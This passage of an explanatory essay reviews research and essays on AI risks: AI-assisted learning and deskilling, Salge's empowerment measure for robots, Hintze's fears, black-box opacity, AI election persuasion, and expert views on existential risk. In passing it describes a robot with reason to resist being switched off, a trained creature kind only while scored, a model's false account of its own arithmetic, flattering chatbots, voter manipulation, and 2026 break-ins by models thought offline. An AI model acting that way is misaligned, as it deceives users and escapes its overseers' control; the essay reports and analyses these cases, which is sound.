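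Serendipity requires a find to be both unexpected and welcome. Diversity, such as the number of genres or political viewpoints in a feed, would be the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor substitute. A listener who already loves opera and punk can have a varied feed with no surprises in it. Someone who listens only to piano jazz may be delighted by an obscure pianist, even though their feed remains as narrow as before. A random feed would be very diverse but mostly unwelcome.

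It would be better to ask people which items surprised them, whether they were glad to see them, and whether they would have found them anyway. The last question is awkward because, before recommendation engines, radio stations, bookshops and friends helped determine what people came across, along with chance.

A recommendation engine could also broaden each person's experience while making people's experiences more alike. Something similar may have happened in Go. Shin and colleagues found that players departed from known sequences earlier after 2016, but Cerioli and colleagues cite other research in which exposure to AI led players to converge on fewer patterns. Go programs differ from recommendation engines, though, because they look for strong moves regardless of the player's taste.

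Part of his objection is philosophical. If a happy surprise loses its value because an algorithm selected it, then a recommendation engine that doubled the number of happy surprises would still be a loss. An experiment can count the surprises, but it can't determine whether luck matters for its own sake.

### Essays, mathematics and giving up

In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab carried out the best-known study of ChatGPT and writing. They had people write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tools. The usual figure for the number of participants is 54, but in their November 2026 review of research on AI in education for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues count 55, including university staff. Of those who used the chatbot, 83 per cent could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

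This is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that Kosmyna's sample was small. Quoting a sentence also tests memory, and people have little reason to remember sentences they did not compose. A manager who signs a letter that an assistant drafted probably cannot quote it either. Kosmyna warns of an "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the paper's title, but poor recall of one essay does not show that anyone's thinking has deteriorated.

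Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in Turkish high schools, with about 1,000 students and four 90-minute sessions of mathematics practice. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, got better marks in practice. When they sat an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. For another group, a version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' guidance largely prevented this harm. The researchers assigned the versions, so the difference cannot be explained by keener students choosing the better tool.

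Liu and colleagues studied effort as well as ability in three experiments with 1,222 American adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had a chatbot for the first problems and then lost it without warning. In the first experiment, they solved 57 per cent of the final problems, against 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass this filter with the AI's help. A second experiment screened participants with a test taken beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

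The gap was 13 points in the reading experiment. People who had lost access to the chatbot also skipped more problems in all three experiments, though the difference in the second was not statistically significant.

Fifteen minutes is too short for the participants to have forgotten fractions, so they had either missed some practice or become less willing to try. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they could choose not to try. The tests came immediately after they lost access to the AI, and the effect might have worn off by that evening. It might also build up over years of daily use, as Liu and colleagues fear, but their experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

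Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Walker and colleagues describe an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on written problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems, which are not. In supervised tests, their odds of answering written problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to graph problems. The researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, but the graph problems gave them a comparison that most before-and-after studies lack.

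### Answers, explanations and practice

Walker and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected about AI in education. The number is small partly because their standard was strict. Of the 868 papers they added in the latest round, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and only 32 of those qualified. A language model did much of the first screening and may have discarded some good studies. Most of the new research on students took place in universities rather than schools, and none of the 52 papers establishes whether gains in learning last.

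They conclude that AI is better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, though neither use has consistent effects. Several experiments support this. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The programmers whom Shen and Tamkin studied scored between 24 and 39 per cent if they relied on the chatbot to write or fix code, and between 65 and 86 per cent if they asked it for concepts or explanations.

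But those participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. Shen and Tamkin's groups were also very small, and the 86 per cent is the average score of two people.

Studies that randomly assigned the type of help have produced conflicting results. Cao and colleagues (2026), whose experiment is in the Stanford review, found that American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that began with encouragement and hints. This seems to contradict the Turkish result, but Cao's students received the answers as feedback on tasks they had worked on, while the Turkish students could get answers instead of doing the work. Answers probably do less harm when students have already tried the task themselves.

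Explanations do not guarantee learning either. In a trial of 6,997 American middle-school students, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that an AI tutor with hints and explanations produced no overall improvement on a later test. But in Sierra Leone, teachers used a guided AI tutor in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a respectable gain for a school programme.

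Few of these studies measure critical thinking itself, and two that come close had opposite results. Stadler and colleagues (2024) found that German university students reasoned less well about a scientific topic after researching it with ChatGPT than with Google. Kao and colleagues (2025) found that Taiwanese 16-year-olds improved at argument and critical thinking after working with a version of ChatGPT that asked them questions.

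### A verdict on each claim

**The findings on judgment are mixed.** The Polish study found evidence of deskilling, the Norwegian trial found none, and Go professionals improved. None of this research tested the hiring and lending decisions that Eisikovits wrote about. A direct test would have half of a group of experienced loan officers follow an algorithm for a year, then have the whole group assess the same applications unaided.

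**Chance discovery: open.** Studies of what people can do give no reason to accept or reject a claim about what they encounter.

**The worry about writing and critical thinking is partly supported.** Students who let AI do their work often learn less from it, and this is the best-supported of Eisikovits's worries. It fits his 2021 essay with Feldman better than the 2023 one, because these students are failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. The evidence on critical thinking in general is mixed, and nobody has yet followed students long enough to know whether they catch up.

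## What dangers do the other republished essays describe?

Scientific American has reprinted at least seven other essays from The Conversation that are relevant to the dangers of AI. Christoph Salge, a robotics researcher, and Arend Hintze, who evolves digital creatures on a computer, each wrote one in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. The rest, from 2023, are by Saurabh Bagchi, a computer engineer; Fung and Lessig; John P. Nelson, who studies the ethics of AI; Bruce Schneier, a security expert; and Mark Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University in the United States.

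| Author | Date in Scientific American | Section label | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salge | 11 July 2017 | Computing | Robots that follow fixed rules hurt people or fail to help them |
| Hintze | 14 July 2017 | Computing | Unforeseen failures, misuse, inequality and, much later, superintelligence |
| Bagchi | 26 May 2023 | Artificial Intelligence | People cannot inspect the systems that make decisions about them |
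| Fung and Lessig | 7 June 2023 | Artificial Intelligence | Machines manipulate voters |
| Eisikovits | 12 July 2023 | Opinion | People lose their judgment |
| Nelson | 2023 | Not known | People overlook the human labour behind AI |
| Schneier | About October 2023 | Not known | Foreign states produce cheap propaganda |
| Bailey | 3 October 2023 | Computing | People depend on systems that nobody understands |

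The list may be incomplete, especially after mid-2024. Scientific American listed 48 reprints over roughly the first half of that year, and none of them is about the dangers of AI. They cover subjects such as tornadoes, cuckoos and the physics of breakdancing.

### Robots that keep options open

Many factory robots shut down when a person comes near. In *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* (2017), Salge points out that this would be useless in a care robot that has to catch someone who is falling. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed three laws for robots. A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Salge objects that "harm" means different things in different settings, and that a robot would have to understand a lot about human life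 to apply the laws.

He and his colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire propose that robots should preserve "empowerment", roughly the ability to affect what happens next. Formally, it is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future sensor states:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, or series of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much someone could learn about the action from the sensor reading. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions, such as picking each equally often.

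If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the sensors can tell apart. For example, a robot on an open floor that can move one square north, south, east or west has four distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log2 4 = 2 bits. In a corridor with walls to the north and south, moving in either of those directions leaves it where it was, so it has three outcomes and its empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits. A robot in a locked cupboard has only one outcome, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment is also zero for a robot whose wheels slip so badly that it lands on a random square whatever it does.

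Salge wants robots to protect people's empowerment as well as their own. If a person can reach four places and a robot unlocks a door to four more, that person gains one bit of empowerment. Restraining someone reduces their empowerment for a while, and seriously injuring them may destroy it. A robot would therefore normally avoid pushing people, but could push someone out of the way of a falling object. It would also have a reason not to lock everyone up for their own safety, which the robots do in the film *I, Robot*.

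Empowerment counts people's options whether or not they want them. A person who gives away their savings or promises to stay in one job has fewer options afterwards, so a robot devoted to their empowerment might try to stop them. Like Bostrom's paper clip maximiser, Salge's robot also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since a robot without power has no empowerment. It might still let them, because being able to switch off a robot is one of their options too. That depends on how much weight the robot gives its own options relative to theirs, which Salge doesn't specify in the essay.

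He admits that the calculation needs to become much more efficient. If a robot has four possible moves at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 4^10, or just over a million, sequences.

Developers of today's chatbots mostly write down in ordinary language how a model should behave instead, and train it accordingly. Language models have weakened Salge's case against rules, because they can read an instruction not to push people and work out the sensible exceptions. But a system can understand a rule and still not follow it well, as the Claude break-ins of 2026 suggest.

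### Hintze's four fears

Hintze describes four fears in *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI* (2017), starting with unforeseen failure. The engineers of the Titanic, the space shuttle and the Chernobyl power plant may have understood each component, but small faults combined in ways they had not expected. Hintze thought AI researchers could make the same mistake by adding one algorithm to another without understanding intelligence. The consequences were minor in 2017, when a faulty program might lose a game of Go, but he expected them to become more serious as people gave AI more responsibility.

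His method, neuroevolution, is meant to reduce this risk. He puts digital creatures in a virtual world, scores them on a task and lets the best reproduce, so that faults show up and are eliminated before anything leaves the simulation. He also suggests rewarding creatures that show kindness and honesty. But selection can act only on what the scoring detects, so a creature that is kind only while being scored would do as well as one that is always kind.

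Hintze also fears misuse, which he says neuroevolution cannot prevent, and wrong social priorities, which could let automation enrich the owners of machines and impoverish everyone else. He calls both moral or political problems rather than scientific ones. That classification is convenient for a scientist, but he seems uneasy with it, because he adds that being a scientist does not absolve him of his humanity.

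The last fear is that a superintelligence, a system that surpasses human intelligence, will no longer need people. Hintze imagines having to persuade it to spare humanity, and worries that war and inequality weaken the case. This assumes the system would care whether people deserve to live, and Bostrom's paper clip maximiser would not.

Hintze thought humanity had between 50 and 250 years to prepare (until sometime between 2067 and 2267). He does not explain this range, and even 2067 now looks late. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. His estimate is not a forecast of superintelligence, but it suggests he thinks something dangerous could arrive before 2067.

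Hintze did foresee that many machines might one day do his own job faster, "tirelessly researching how to make even smarter machines", and this development may matter most for his dates. In November 2026 METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI speeds up AI research, a forecast based on the pace of human researchers will give dates that are too late. How much too late is disputed, and a model that crosses the warning threshold is still some way short of superintelligence.

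### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a system whose inner workings are hidden, either because its owner keeps them secret or because nobody understands them. Bagchi's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* (2023) is mostly about secrecy. He divides a machine-learning system into the algorithm that learns, the data it learns from and the finished model that people use. Developers can hide any of these. The algorithm is often public, so they tend to hide the model or the data to protect their intellectual property.

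Bagchi worries about loan applicants rather than the loan officers who concerned Eisikovits. Applicants who know why a bank's model turned them down can appeal, or change their circumstances and try again. Bagchi also argues that secrecy doesn't make software safe, because attackers can work out how a program behaves by watching it closely. Publishing the details lets well-meaning experts find the weaknesses too.

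He calls a system with nothing hidden a "glass box", but concedes that researchers do not fully understand deep learning even then. Bailey bases his whole essay on this point. A law that forces a bank to disclose its model cannot ensure that anyone will understand it. For instance, anyone can download an open-weight model and look at its billions of numbers without learning why it gave a particular answer.

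In *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* (2023), Bailey argues that to trust someone, people must be able to predict what that person will do and expect them to do what they should. He imagines a self-driving car that has to choose between hitting a child and swerving, which could injure its passengers. A human driver could explain the choice afterwards, but Bailey writes that the car could not, and that nobody could find the reason by looking through its trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

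Chatbots will explain almost anything they do, but their explanations may not be true. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced which internal features of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced others, then altered some to check whether the answer changed as expected. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

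Bailey was therefore too pessimistic about examining a model's inner workings, but right to doubt that a model can explain itself. Lindsey and colleagues also said that tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even then. People's accounts of their own decisions are not fully reliable either. Bailey calls the human driver's explanation a "rationalization", and the word also fits the model's explanation of its sum.

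His step from "unexplainable" to "unpredictable" is weaker. Testing lets people predict the effects of many medicines that they cannot fully explain. But tests of AI are a good guide only to situations like the ones tested, which may not include a child running into the road.

Vyacheslav Polonski, then a researcher at Oxford, took nearly the opposite view in *People Don't Trust AI* (2018), which Scientific American also reprinted. He held that people do not need to understand AI's inner workings, and cited a study in which people who could slightly modify an algorithm were more satisfied with its decisions and more likely to use it again. Polonski was asking what makes people trust AI rather than whether they should, which was Bailey's question, so a control that makes users comfortable without making the system any safer would satisfy him but not Bailey.

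Bailey also wrote that AI does not adjust its behaviour to how others perceive it. That claim looks less accurate now, because a chatbot that flatters its users is adjusting to them, arguably too much.

Bailey is more persuasive about supervision. He writes that the US Department of Defense requires a human either "in the loop", who must start any action that the AI recommends, or "on the loop", who can interrupt it. He doubts that this will last once AI systems are nested inside one another and act too fast for anyone to step in. Supervision may fail even when the AI acts more slowly. The 2026 break-ins each took hours of active work, which left time to intervene, but the people responsible believed the models were offline.

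### A machine for changing votes

Fung and Lessig's imaginary machine, Clogger, has a single aim, which is to get its client elected. In the version of *How AI Could Take Over Elections* that they revised for Scientific American, it improves on existing campaign software in three ways:

1. It writes messages for each voter individually, and can produce millions of different ones over a campaign.
2. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, gets feedback and does more of what works.
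3. It carries on a conversation, adapting to each voter's replies and to what it has learned from others.

Clogger's messages don't have to mention politics or be true. It might bury an opponent's message under sports news for a sports fan, or time an incontinence advert to appear beside it. If the other party buys a similar machine, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger, the party with the better machine wins. They argue that the election is then no longer democratic, because the machines have manipulated the voters and left them no free choice, even though the speeches, voting and counting go ahead as usual.

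Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 test parts of this. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 vote, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In the experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

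Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *How AI threatens communities sustain democracy and what we can do*, a page from a Stanford scholarship programme, puts the shift at up to 10 points and calls this nearly four times the effect of traditional political advertisements, but that comparison applies to the American result of 3.9 points.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It covers all three of Clogger's improvements. Tailoring messages to the individual added very little. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and conversation worked better than a written message. Among people who disagreed at the start, the most persuasive set-up shifted opinion by about 25 points.

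So Fung and Lessig seem to have been right about two of the three features and wrong about the one that sounds most sinister. They may also have been right about truth, since the chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

This doesn't mean that a campaign could move the electorate by 25 points. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, while most voters would close the window. The researchers also measured opinions on a scale, not votes. If both parties have such machines, the effects may partly cancel out. Clogger would also have trouble learning what works because ballots are secret, so it would have to rely on polls or what people told it. Still, elections can be very close. According to the Knight-Hennessy page, 80,000 voters decided the 2016 election, and sending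 conversational messages to every registered American voter would cost under a million dollars.

Fung and Lessig recommend stronger privacy laws, which would keep personal data out of the machine, and labels on machine-written messages. If tailoring messages to individuals matters as little as the British experiments suggest, privacy laws would help less than Fung and Lessig hoped.

In *How AI Could Help China and Russia Meddle in U.S. Elections* (2023), Schneier warned that language models make propaganda so cheap that more countries, and people inside the United States, would try it. He thought distribution was the hard part, since a propagandist needs fake accounts and platforms delete them. Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to one Chinese campaign. AI could help with distribution by running thousands of "persona bots" that chat about ordinary life and only occasionally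 bring up politics.

Schneier allowed that it might all turn out fine, and 2024 gave him some reason for relief. *The Apocalypse That Wasn't*, which he wrote with Nathan Sanders, reviews that year's elections, in which 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote.

### Loss of control without superintelligence

Only one of the dangers in these essays, the last one Hintze describes, requires a superintelligence. Fung and Lessig say that "human collective disempowerment" might not require one, only campaign consultants with powerful tools. Their "disempowerment" has little to do with the empowerment Salge measures in bits, because a voter under Clogger's influence has as many candidates to choose from as before but no longer really makes the choice.

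The writers differ on whether people could lose control of AI. Hintze thinks it is a remote possibility. Bailey fears it could happen gradually, as people hand so many fast decisions to machines that they have no option but to trust them. Salge treats control as an engineering problem that his group may be able to solve. Schneier describes propagandists who are dangerous because they are firmly in control of their AI tools.

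In *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans* (2023), Nelson calls the fear of extinction "overwrought" because language models depend entirely on people. He imagines training a model on seven sentences about bears, three of which say that bears are secretly robots. The model would repeat that claim more readily than any other, and only human feedback could correct it. Much of that feedback comes from poorly paid workers, including Kenyans who read descriptions of sexual violence for no more than $2 an hour so that ChatGPT would not reproduce them.

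His point about hidden labour still holds, but his list of what language models cannot do is out of date. He wrote that they could not assess arguments or accurately summarise the plot of a film, and the AI agents of 2026 do much harder work. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check without a person rating each one. In any case, dependence on people does not make a technology safe, since Chernobyl, Hintze's example, depended on its staff.

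### Five experts and a show of hands

In October 2025, The Conversation asked five Australian academics whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no and two said yes.

Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability, said no partly on technical grounds. In his contribution, printed alongside Shafiabady's and three others, he called current systems "stochastic parrots" that match patterns and cannot reason. Simon Coghlan, an ethicist, saw little evidence that a devastating superintelligence was coming soon, though he did not rule out a breakthrough. He thought such fears could distract from present harms, a claim that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not support. Sarah Vivienne Bentley, who works on responsible innovation, answered no because people write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat is "human, not machine".

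Niusha Shafiabady, a specialist in computational intelligence, said yes. She argued that as systems become more capable, they make large-scale misuse more likely and erode human control, and she considered a 5 per cent chance of extinction small but not negligible. Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of AI, also said yes, but he was more worried about people using AI to destroy civilisation than about AI doing so by itself. He saw military use and mass surveillance as the clearest route.

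Mirjalili and Bentley gave opposite answers but largely agree that the danger comes from people. Mirjalili counts a catastrophe that people cause with AI as a risk from AI, and Bentley does not. A three-to-two vote among five people is weak evidence of expert opinion, especially when the voters interpret the question differently. Snoswell and Coghlan disagree with Shafiabady about the technology itself, and the work that AI agents could do by mid-2026 counts against the idea that these systems only imitate reasoning.

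### Scientific American's own opinion pieces

The opinion articles that Scientific American did not take from The Conversation are just as divided. *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous—Whether It's Conscious or Not* warns that rapid self-improvement will soon threaten human control, and *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a halt to development. But Joseph Jones, in a piece that West Virginia University lists as *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* (2024), wrote that people should fear their own failure to keep up with technology. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, argued that people have plenty of time to build in fail-safes because AI develops gradually, and that no prediction of apocalypse has ever come true. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because no one would be alive to consider it if a prediction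 of human extinction had been correct.
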